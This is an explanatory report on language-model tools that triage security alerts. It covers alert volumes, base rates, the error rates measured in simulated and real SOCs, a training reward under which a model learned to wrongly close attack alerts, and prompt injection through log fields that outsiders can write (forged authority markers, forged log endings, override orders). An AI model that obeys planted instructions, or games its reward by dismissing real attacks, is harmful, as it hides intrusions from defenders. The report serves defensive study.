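# How AI security and decision-support tools can be misled by the context they read

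## What these tools decide and whose words they read

Organisations that run computer networks have to decide many times a day whether activity on those networks is an attack. Many now give part of this work to language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The model receives a description of the activity, along with what the organisation knows about the people and machines involved. It returns a label such as benign or malicious, usually with a written explanation.

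The same activity can be legitimate or criminal. For example, a backup and a theft can use the same command to copy every file on a server. The tools therefore decide by context, which here means everything they read besides the event itself, including names, comments, tickets, stated reasons and earlier messages. Attackers write part of that context. How far this lets them steer a verdict depends on how an alert moves through the organisation and who wrote each piece of evidence along the way.

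### From a log entry to a verdict

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides a SOC's work into five steps: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate those that matter and respond to the real ones.

Collection begins with logs, the records that programs keep of what they did. A laptop logs each program that starts, a web server logs each page someone requests, and a database logs each table someone reads. The SOC gathers these logs in a SIEM (a security information and event management system), which makes them searchable in one place. The SIEM checks them against detection rules, each of which describes a pattern, such as a long run of failed logins followed by a success. When a pattern appears, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice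 that some activity may be an attack.

Most alerts turn out not to be real threats. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, attribute this partly to rules that aim for broad coverage and so fire repeatedly on ordinary patterns. Many of the resulting alerts are what they call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched something suspicious but the activity was legitimate in that particular environment. Only a check of the local context could show this. In their test set of 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, the largest group was 433 alerts about successful logins to a mail server, none of which was related to the attack in the recording.

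Triage means deciding which alerts a person must look at and which ones the team can close. Tier-1 analysts do it first and escalate what they cannot dismiss to more specialised colleagues. They can mistake harmless activity for an attack (a false positive), which takes up an analyst's time, or judge an attack harmless (a false negative). Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, in which case the attack continues.

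Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, traced the whole process from log events to a language model in a simulated company with 35 log sources, modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. In a day, 422,509 events led detectors to raise 4,732 signals, each a weak hint about a single fact. A second stage added up the signals about the same or linked people, devices or services and produced 85 alerts. Only these alerts went to the language model, about one for every five thousand events. Canale warns that the simulation is easier than reality because every system in it keeps logs and the identifiers in different logs match. The proportions in a real company will differ, but this filtering makes it practical to use a slow and fairly expensive model at the last stage.

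The model in this set-up received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and entries from the company's identity tables, which tie a device to its owner or a running service to the program it came from. It returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the identifiers of the events it relied on. In the simplest version, a benign verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert, and all other alerts went to an analyst.

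Other designs let the model look for evidence itself. A language model that can call tools, and so act as well as answer, is called an agent. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, the agent starts from one alert and has to choose what to search for in the SIEM before it closes or escalates the alert. Eilertsen (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, fixed more of the investigation in advance. Prepared queries give the model an overview of the logs, which it uses to pick further queries. It then extracts the raw evidence from the results and gives a final verdict. The verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of the same model without the procedure. However, each query can give the model more text to read, and some of that text may come from the attacker.

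### Alerts, files, requests and actions

Alerts concern things that have already happened, but organisations also use AI models to judge what files and code would do before anyone runs them. Canale's simulated company had such a check, a neural network that scored the raw bytes of each new program the first time a device ran it. A language model can read source code as a programmer would, including the comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program.

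Requests from users are a third case. Someone may ask an AI service how a known software flaw can give access to a server, either to test their own company's machines or to break into someone else's. Whether such a "dual-use" request serves defence or attack depends on who is asking and why, and often the only evidence of either is what the person typed.

In the last case, an agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to an outside address, and a check, which may be a second model, allows or blocks it before it happens. A mistake here takes effect immediately, whereas a wrongly closed alert leaves some chance that a later alert will expose the attack.

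The share of the evidence that comes from the outsider varies considerably. In a request, all of it may come from the outsider, and a malicious file may be entirely the attacker's work. An alert usually combines the attacker's text with facts that the company's own systems recorded, so the tool can compare the two. But when an employee reports a suspicious email, the main evidence is the suspected attacker's own email.

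### What companies have switched on

Some tools advise, producing a verdict or a summary that a person decides how to use. Others act, and their verdict takes effect without a person in between. The product in Help Net Security's *Corelight’s Agentic Triage turns SOC alerts into evidence-backed investigations* (2026) advises. It investigates the riskiest accounts and machines each day and shows every query behind its conclusion. The analyst then triggers the response with one click, for example a forced logout or a password reset.

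Microsoft sells both sorts. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on the blog for the company's Defender security suite, separates assistive features, which summarise incidents and answer analysts' questions in a chat, from autonomous agents. According to Microsoft, one of these agents, the Security Alert Triage Agent, starts when a supported alert appears, assigns the alert to itself and works through the evidence. It labels false alarms as false positives and resolves them, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds a real threat. By the spring of 2026, the agent was generally available for phishing reports and still in preview for cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report are harmless, and that the agent closes those reports itself.

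An attacker wants the alert closed, a step that vendors tend to describe as clerical work. Under Microsoft's arrangement, a person is brought in only when the agent judges an alert malicious. The agent leaves an explanation of each verdict for analysts, but an alert judged benign closes whether or not anyone reads the explanation.

Google Cloud offers a similar agent, also generally available, which investigates alerts and can help automate closing them and making the repairs that follow. It had handled more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of its verdicts were right. TechInformed, in *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, noted that Google says analysts stay in control of "critical, high-impact actions".

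A few products respond automatically, blocking or cutting off a suspected attacker without a person's approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) covers an agent that contains threats to user accounts by itself when its confidence is high. The system in Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* (2026) starts containment as soon as a fixed detection rule matches, although the vendor also presents its models' real-time verdicts as input for response actions. Both accounts rely on the vendors' own claims about their products. The range of products is still growing. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported in November that four defensive agents on a new Microsoft platform had become generally available.

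Many organisations use AI security tools, but fewer rely on them. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 security professionals used AI or machine-learning tools in their SOC, with 36% having made them part of a defined workflow and 43% using them outside one. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it. According to a World Economic Forum release of May 2026, 77% of organisations use AI in their cyber operations. In a separate SANS Institute survey on AI, 27% of practitioners called their deployment mature production, and most were running pilots or using AI in a supporting role.

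In 2026, these tools therefore seem normally to advise people rather than act on their own. The largest suppliers offer automatic closing of alerts, while automatic containment seems uncommon. This reading is tentative because the survey figures cover AI in general, including some older machine learning without language models, and none of them isolates the organisations that let a model close an alert without a person seeing it.

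### A database copied at night

Suppose a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, copies a company's customer database to storage outside the company at night. The job carries a note, "approved migration", and a ticket number. The size of the transfer triggers a detection rule, and the alert goes to a language model.

The company may be moving its customer records to a new supplier, and the engineers chose the night because few customers would notice a slow database. Or someone may have stolen the account's credentials, chosen the night because few employees would be watching, and typed a plausible note. In both cases, the same account reads the same tables and sends the same number of bytes to the same kind of place, so even careful reasoning about the event alone can't distinguish them.

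Canale's simulation included thefts that read whole database tables and harmless nightly backups that look similar. At first, every method that kept false alarms within what analysts could handle missed the thefts that showed up only as volume in a single log. Canale then added a baseline of how many rows each account normally reads from each table at each hour of the day, with a similar one for copying between sites, and flagged large departures from it. This caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts by copying between sites. Because Canale wrote the fix after seeing the gap, 29 of 39 probably overstates how well it works, but the comparison shows how much detection can depend on a single piece of context, the usual activity at that hour.

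The same holds when a model reads the alert. When Canale withheld the identity tables from one of the models, the share of all attacks that still reached an analyst fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. Ignoring context would protect a tool from misleading context but leave it of little use.

It matters which context the tool reads. The table uses the night-time copy as its example and assumes that the attacker controls the service account but doesn't have an employee's login or control the database or the ticket system.

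| Evidence about the copy | Who can write it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The note "approved migration" | Attacker | Nothing about approval |
| The ticket number in the note | Attacker | Nothing until someone looks up the ticket |
| The job's name and command line | Attacker | What ran, but not why |
| The text of the ticket | Ordinary employee | That someone with a staff login described a migration |
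| The approval on the ticket | A second employee, with the ticket system recording who and when | Whether another person agreed to this copy |
| The account, the time and the number of rows read | Independent system (the database's own log) | That the copy took place, and its size |
| The owner of the outside storage | Independent system (the company's register of approved storage) | Whether the company controls the destination |

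The top three rows are attacker-writable fields, parts of the evidence whose content an attacker can choose. They are also the only rows that give a reason for the copy without further searching, and a model that receives only the alert may see little else. To use the lower rows, a person or program must open the ticket and check that it exists, that it covers this database and this destination, and that a second person approved it. The word "approved" in the note has no provenance, meaning no record of who wrote it or whether anyone checked it.

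Even the independent rows can mislead. An attacker cannot edit the time in the database's log but can choose when to start the copy. If the copy starts at the usual backup hour, the log is accurate but the theft looks like a backup. The employee rows are even less reliable if the thief works for the company or has also taken over a colleague's login.

Products already exist for similar alerts. Microsoft (2025) lists its Data Security Triage Agent as generally available worldwide. The agent sorts alerts about data leaving a company and about risky insiders, puts the most serious first and explains why.

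### What the attacker can reach

The attacker is an outsider with modest power, who can make systems log events and scanners read files but cannot change the tool itself. Anyone who visits a public website can write to its log, because each visit normally carries a User-Agent, a short text that identifies the browser or program and that the visitor can set to anything. The laboratory attack in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* used this field to reach a model that summarised logs for analysts. Someone who has already broken into a machine or an account can write more. Canale's attacker, for example, chose the malicious program's location, its command line and the justification typed into a form.

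Seymour argues in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, that every AI agent in a security operations center (SOC) reads logs that attackers write "in large part". That fits a public web server's logs better than a database's, where the attacker picks a name and a note and the database supplies the rest. But one field may be enough to mislead the model if the model gives it weight, whether it contains an instruction to the model (prompt injection) or a false but plausible explanation (a cover story).

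The outsider cannot reach the model, its standing instructions, the detection rules, the identity tables or anything the tool has learned in use. Microsoft's agent, for instance, can store analysts' corrections of its phishing verdicts as lessons for later cases, but only people with the right permissions can add one.

One tool's output can become another tool's evidence. *The blind sentinel* notes that AI summaries may pass into other security tools and escalation workflows. If the summary of the night-time copy repeats the attacker's claim that the migration was approved, and a second tool reads that summary from a ticket, the claim is now in a document that the company's own software wrote. It has moved from the first row of the table to the fourth without anyone checking it.

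The outsider may also get more than one try. Canale gave the simulated attacker only the verdict after each attempt, which makes it an adaptive attacker, one that uses the result to change its text and try again. Real intruders seldom see the verdict, but they can often guess it, because a stolen account that still works the next morning suggests that nobody acted on the alert.

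## How often the verdicts are wrong when nobody is attacking

AI triage tools close alerts for some real attacks even when nobody has tried to deceive them. Experiments on deception have to account for these errors, because a tool that closes an alert after an attacker adds a cover story might have closed it anyway. Canale prepared 46 simulated attacks for such an experiment, and the cheaper of the two models tested closed 19 of them before the attacker had added any text.

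### Rare attacks among many alerts

Suppose that a company's detection rules raise 1,000 alerts a day, and that 10 of these come from real attacks. The base rate, the share of real attacks among everything the tool judges, is then 1%. Suppose also that an AI tool flags 95% of the attacks for an analyst, wrongly flags 10% of the harmless alerts and closes the rest. An average day looks like this:

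| | Flagged | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All alerts | 108.5 | 891.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 108.5 flagged alerts are attacks, just under 9%. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a system flags something harmless. A rate of 10% therefore means that the tool wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless alerts, not that one alarm in ten is false. For half the alarms to be real, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the harmless alerts.

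Overall accuracy is a poor guide at these proportions. The tool is right on about 90% of the alerts, but a program that closed every alert unread would be right on 99%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection and says the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

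The volume in the example is realistic, perhaps a little low. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) gives an average of about 450,000 alerts a year per organisation, or some 1,230 a day. A survey covered in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) found an average of 4,330 a day, of which analysts investigated 37%. A company that sells AI for security operations paid for that survey.

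The base rate is harder to establish. In The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), 5.8% of alerts were genuine risks, but this covers only alerts about the use of AI. *One Missed Threat Per Week* also estimates that 54 real threats a year are hidden among an organisation's low-severity alerts. It describes this as 1% of 450,000 alerts, but 1% would be 4,500. The estimate would fit 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents. About 1.2% of all alerts would then be real, which is close to the example, but this is a guess at the intended calculation.

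### When closing an alert is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a particular alert is an attack. Write C_miss for the cost of closing a real attack and C_fp for the cost of sending a harmless alert to an analyst. Closing the alert costs p × C_miss on average. Passing it on costs (1 − p) × C_fp, since the analyst's time is wasted only if the alert was harmless. Closing is the cheaper choice when

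p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

p < C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1/1,001 probability of an attack, or just under 0.1%. The tool should therefore escalate an alert even when it is 99% likely to be harmless.

The tool in the example passes the test. Of the 891.5 alerts it closes each day, 0.5 are attacks, or about 0.06%. The company still misses one real attack every two days, but at these prices, having analysts read every alert would cost more. If the tool caught fewer than about 91% of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms, the alerts it closes would be too risky on average for it to close.

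The harm from each kind of error is rarely constant. A missed attack on the customer database does more harm than one on a spare laptop, so the threshold should be lower for the database. False alarms also do more harm as the queue grows, because a team that already leaves most alerts unread may investigate a false alarm instead of a real attack.

The rule also needs a reliable value of p, and a model's stated confidence is a weak substitute. Canale's basic set-up could close an alert at a confidence of 0.7, which, taken literally, allows a 30% chance of an attack, about 300 times the threshold above. Canale also checked the stated confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The cheaper model scored 0.25 and the stronger one 0.18.

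### Attacks lost in a simulated company

Real companies seldom know which attacks they missed. Canale's simulation, published as a preprint in November 2026, avoids this problem because the simulator records which events belong to which attack. The simulated company has 200 employees and faces 26 types of attack. It also has plenty of harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

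The main triage test covered two simulated days, but the first 12 hours were a warm-up and did not count. In the remaining day and a half there were 73 attacks, and the earlier detection stages found 39 of them. The other 34 never reached the language model, which is the last stage, so it could not have caught them.

One attack often raises several alerts. If the model closes one of them, an analyst may still find the attack through another. Canale therefore counts an "attack case lost" only when the attack had at least one alert before triage and has none left afterwards. The results for two of Google's Gemini models were as follows:

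| | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Attack cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, searching for evidence with tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the company had already detected. Letting Gemini 4 search for more evidence kept it from removing three of these attacks but nearly tripled its false alarms.

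The models cited only events that were in the material they had received. When Canale repeated a triage run, each of the 169 alerts got the same verdict as before, so asking again would not have exposed the mistakes.

Attacks made up 57% of the alerts in this test, far more than in a real SOC, so most of the alerts left open after triage were real attacks (88% with Gemini 4). If the same error rates held for the 1,000 daily alerts in the earlier example, Gemini 4 would catch about six of the ten attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms would be real. About 0.4% of the alerts it closed would be attacks, which is four times the threshold that applies when missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

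This is one author's preprint on simulated data, and the table rests on 39 attacks from a single run. It is good evidence that a large fall in false alarms can hide many lost attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how many attacks a particular company would lose. (Canale also tested a complete pipeline in which fixed rules limited what the model could close, and it lost far fewer.)

### A training reward that made closing pay

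Canale also tried to train a better triage model, starting from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that a company can run on its own hardware. Canale first used supervised training on labelled alerts, then reinforcement learning, in which the model gives several answers for each alert, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The formula gave 1 point for a correct verdict. Sending an attack to a person for review earned half a point, while closing it lost 1 point. For a harmless alert, review earned nothing and a verdict of malicious lost half a point. The formula also gave points for citing the right evidence, but the following calculation leaves them out.

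If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and review earns 0.5p. Closing earns more when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. The scheme therefore rewarded the model for closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. In terms of the closing rule, it treated a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review.

To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training data and collected 83 alerts from attacks of those types. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. All six reinforcement-learning runs raised that rate, to between 43% and 86%. The rate for familiar attacks also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised training lowered the rates to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar ones, and the model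 still closed 89% of the false alarms.

Two of the six runs used a heavier penalty, deducting 5 points instead of 1 for closing an attack, so closing an alert was the better choice only when the probability of an attack was below about 15%. Compared with the same runs under the old penalty, wrongful closures of unseen attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The heavier penalty did not help consistently, partly because the training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the other answers for the same alert and then rescales the differences. If all the answers are either "close" or "review", a closed attack gets the same relative score whether the penalty is 1 point or 5.

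The incentive is a plausible cause of the extra closures, but Canale treats it as a hypothesis. The model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so its real estimate of p is unknown. Of the 83 alerts from unseen attack types, 56 involved the use of emergency access when there was no emergency, so the finding about new attacks depends heavily on that type. In a separate run where the training data covered every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%.

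### When a search finds nothing

To examine how models reach these verdicts, Tsegai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, under five procedures. These ranged from a quick look with up to three searches to longer investigations in which the model checked its own work. The procedures missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts in the test set, and the quick look missed the fewest.

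Under a procedure that chose each search based on the previous one, GPT-4.1 closed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned a record, but 98.6% when none did. An empty result doesn't rule out an attack, because the model may have searched for the wrong thing. Yet the model often closed the alert without checking whether it had searched enough.

This habit looks sensible overall because most alerts are harmless. Across the five procedures, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. An organisation that looked only at the share of correct closures could easily overlook the problem.

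Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first form, the model made most of its changes without any new evidence.

Most of the missed attacks were detectable. At least one of the five procedures caught 199 of the 225, and only three attack alerts had the same log text as harmless activity. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system of several agents that closes an alert only after finding evidence that it is harmless or completing a sufficient search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. The system did almost as well with a small open model.

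Those rates would satisfy the closing rule, and about 45% of alarms in the 1,000-alert example would be real. They probably overstate the system's accuracy, because its designers had studied the earlier failures on the same alerts. The test also covers few of the attacks that a SOC worries about, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

### Stronger models and real alerts

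Newer models can do much better on small tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks in a public dataset and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless alerts. But with only 50 harmless alerts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean nearly 60 false alarms a day in the earlier example. On a second dataset, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught four of five attacks. Claude also flagged three of 30 harmless alerts, the same 10% false-positive rate as in the example.

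Stellar Cyber, a security vendor, ran a trial of its tool on alerts from real customers. According to the company's release in Help Net Security, *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), the tool processed 138,475 alerts over 124 days and closed 64% of them as false positives. That would be about 88,600 closures. However, Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports 8,047 closures and describes them as 64% of the tool's verdicts, which implies only about 12,600 verdicts. The two accounts conflict over what the 64% refers to.

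Even if the totals were consistent, 99.7% agreement would not mean a 0.3% miss rate. The tool and the analyst can both close an alert about a real attack, and an analyst who sees the tool's verdict first may simply accept it. Agreement is also high when most alerts are harmless and both close nearly all of them.

Academic tests are more open about their methods but small. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 178 hand-labelled alerts. Several models caught a large share of the true positives, but a linear support vector machine, a much simpler statistical method, struck the best balance between catching them and avoiding false alarms. The language models were considerably worse at ranking alerts by urgency.

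In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou used an agent on eight real tickets in a university SOC. The agent cut the time per ticket by about 40%, but eight tickets are far too few to estimate how often it would miss an attack. If 1% of alerts were attacks, even 10,000 independently checked alerts would contain only about 100 attacks.

Models can also be too cautious. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, GPT-5-mini detected malicious cases better than the other models tested, but it labelled every benign case uncertain. It would have sent every false alarm to analysts and saved them few decisions. The experiment covered only one attack scenario, so it doesn't show that the model is always this cautious.

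Conventional tools also mark real attacks as resolved. The Hacker News describes memory scans, run after 82,000 alerts on laptops and other devices, that found 2,600 active infections. The security software on those devices had already marked 51% of the infected machines as "mitigated". These figures come from a vendor, but they show why an AI tool's misses need to be compared with those of the process it replaces.

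### Many errors from one cause

In the worked example, false alarms occur at a steady rate of about 99 a day. In practice, one change can cause thousands at once, even when the long-run average looks acceptable.

Using 184,103 real Windows files, Canale found such a weakness in the neural network that scored new programs from their raw bytes. A toolchain, the software that turns source code into a finished program, leaves recognisable patterns in the result. The network sent 0.09% of harmless files for closer inspection when they came from toolchains in the training data, but 29.9% when they came from a toolchain that Canale had left out of training.

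A stricter threshold would not have solved this, because the network gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files a score above 0.999. It had apparently learned to recognise familiar build tools and to treat other files as suspicious. A model that used the files' structure instead of their raw bytes remained accurate. In the simulated company, the network on its own would have raised 57 false alarms a day if 300 new harmless programs from the unfamiliar toolchain arrived daily, and 539 if 3,000 did.

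Microsoft's customers had a comparable problem on 5 February 2026, when Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, began quarantining legitimate messages. Microsoft's service notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule for web addresses that was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. The service was treating harmless links as phishing links, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026). The incident lasted until 12 February. Many messages needed manual review before release, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?*. The same article describes a 2024 incident in which a change in how the system used the creation dates of web domains disrupted mail for more than two weeks.

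Several such failures occurred in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists one in May, when a machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam, and an earlier one in which anti-spam systems quarantined legitimate messages. In September, a bug stopped users from opening links in Exchange Online and Microsoft Teams.

These reports attribute the failures to detection rules, software bugs and a machine-learning model, and none mentions a language model. But a vendor that changes a triage model or its instructions for all customers at once could cause the same kind of failure. An organisation that saw a sudden rise in wrong verdicts would therefore have to rule out a faulty update before concluding that an attacker had deceived the tool.

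## Instructions planted in logs, alerts and malware

An attacker who wants a wrong verdict can plant text in the evidence, which the language model may then follow as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a thief could give a program a name that includes an order to label the alert harmless. The name should make the model more suspicious, but a model that follows the order will close the alert.

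*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) traces the first academic account of prompt injection to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, where the user types the text that hijacks an application. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, where an attacker plants the text in content that the model retrieves. Injection against security tools is normally indirect, because the attacker has written part of the material that the model needs to answer the analyst's question.

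*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies indirect injections by the change the attacker intends, whether or not the model makes it. To find out whether a planted instruction worked, researchers have to compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the instruction.

### How an outsider's text reaches the model

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise the last hour of activity on a public web server. During that hour, an outsider requested a page and chose the web address, the User-Agent and any form input. The server logged the request, even if it returned only an error. The SIEM stored the log entry unchanged, because defenders need to see exactly what a suspicious visitor sent.

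The summarising tool now builds the prompt, the text the model receives, by adding the analyst's question and then the log entries to the vendor's standing instructions. The prompt contains both the vendor's sentence about how to describe an attack and the outsider's sentence about how to describe this one, all as plain text. The tool can put markers around the log entries, but the markers are text too, and an outsider can type something that resembles them.

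LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a demonstration by a consultant at a security company, compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. They infer which sentences are instructions from wording and position, and can be wrong.

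An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or document has to get someone to open it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs don't require this step, because the server records whatever it receives. A single request can carry both an attack and the instruction to overlook it. The attacker in the paper's tests has no login or access to the internal network, and knows only that a language model reads the logs at some point.

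A planted instruction can also take effect long after the outsider who wrote it has disconnected. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call the attack "passive" because the instruction stays in storage until an analyst asks the model about that part of the log.

### What the attacker wants the model to write

The most obvious aim is to make the tool label an attack benign, so that the alert is closed or the attack is left out of a summary. To succeed, the planted text has to outweigh any evidence of the attack.

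An attacker may also want a false alarm. In a demonstration from Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, planted text led an agent to report an ordinary update task for Microsoft's Edge browser as malicious and to invent reasons for the suspicion. Analysts who investigate such a report lose time on a harmless program while the real intrusion continues. A false alarm may be easier to produce than a false "benign", since the model's task is to find threats, but the experiments described here do not compare the two directly.

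The third aim is to leave the defenders with no usable analysis. An attacker can do this with text that makes the model refuse the task or stop halfway, without making any claim about whether a file is harmful. How much the attacker gains depends on what the tool does with an unfinished case. In Canale's basic set-up, only a confident "benign" closed an alert, so an interrupted analysis would have gone to a person. The attacker would have used up some of an analyst's time but hidden nothing. A tool that assumes there is no threat when an answer is missing would let the attack through.

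Seymour lists all three effects and adds a fourth, in which the attacker directs an agent's tools. This fourth effect depends on what the agent can do as well as its judgement.

### Forty-eight tests of one small model

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on artificial log entries. Each test used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or attempts to log in with stolen passwords. In each of those 120, they added text to one randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to. They left the 80 harmless entries unchanged.

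The added text came in four styles:

- A direct override orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the entry benign.
- A forged authority marker makes the order appear to come from someone such as the SOC's administrator.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log, followed by what looks like a finished verdict.
- An obfuscated order carries a label that makes it look like encoded data.

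The model's task was to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The four styles, three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 combinations.

The undefended version pasted the fields straight into the prompt. The structured version put tags around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised version added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The constrained version used the tags without the filter and forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences.

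Direct overrides never made the model label an attack benign, whatever the defence. They did a little better against summaries, with success rates of up to 15%. Forged authority was the most effective style against labels and forged structure the most effective against summaries:

| Defence | Attacks labelled benign, forged authority | Summaries spoiled, forged structure | Average over all styles and tasks |
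|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Structured | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Constrained | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

A rate of 68% means the model called about 82 of the 120 attacks benign. Pandey and Bhujang report a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points for the main rates, so the fall from 68% to 15% is clear, but the rise from 15% to 22% may be chance.

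The paper did not report a run without planted text, which would have shown how often the model missed these attacks anyway. The obfuscated orders are a rough substitute. They succeeded 0% of the time in every label and summary test, so the model recognised all 120 attacks even with odd text attached. Unless the odd text made the model more likely to flag the attacks, the forged authority marker probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

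Pandey and Bhujang's 96% for summaries includes any summary that accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. One summary described an entry with an obvious SQL injection as "routine application traffic". The summaries in this test never gave an explicit "benign" label, so a monitoring program that searched them for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

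Forged authority succeeded more often in the constrained version (33%) than in the structured one (15%), even though the constrained version's fixed form of answer leaves the model no room for misleading prose. Pandey and Bhujang reason that the model reads the forged marker before it chooses an answer, so limiting the answers comes too late. This explains why the constraint failed to help, but not convincingly why forged authority succeeded more often with it.

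The averages also understate what a capable attacker could do, because they include styles that hardly ever worked. If the attacker knows the best style for each task, the average success rate across the three tasks is 68% without a defence, 43% with the structured version, 26% with the sanitised one and 30% with the constrained one. The constrained version is no longer the best on this measure, but the gap between it and the sanitised version is too small to rank them.

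Recommendations were harder to manipulate than summaries, but a manipulated recommendation has a more direct effect because the model advises against acting on a real attack. Forged structure caused this in 39% of cases without a defence, and forged authority still did so in 20% of cases with the constrained version.

### Why the reported rates range from almost nothing to 88%

Two other experiments from 2026 had contrasting results. In the first, Karanjai and colleagues built LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. They tested three commercial language models against attacks with four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. The planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. When they spread an instruction over several entries, which can defeat a filter that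 checks entries one at a time, it succeeded 76.4% of the time.

They then combined input filters, stricter instructions to the model and checks on its output. This cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These figures fit a starting rate of about 88%, since the same cut from 83.4% would leave 8.0%. The defence result may therefore be for the most vulnerable case rather than the average.

A remaining success rate of 8.4% could still matter, because an outsider can send as many requests as they like. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.4% chance, at least one would succeed 58% of the time. In practice, however, similar attempts against one model tend to succeed or fail together. The failed attempts, about nine of the ten, would also remain in the log with their instructions visible.

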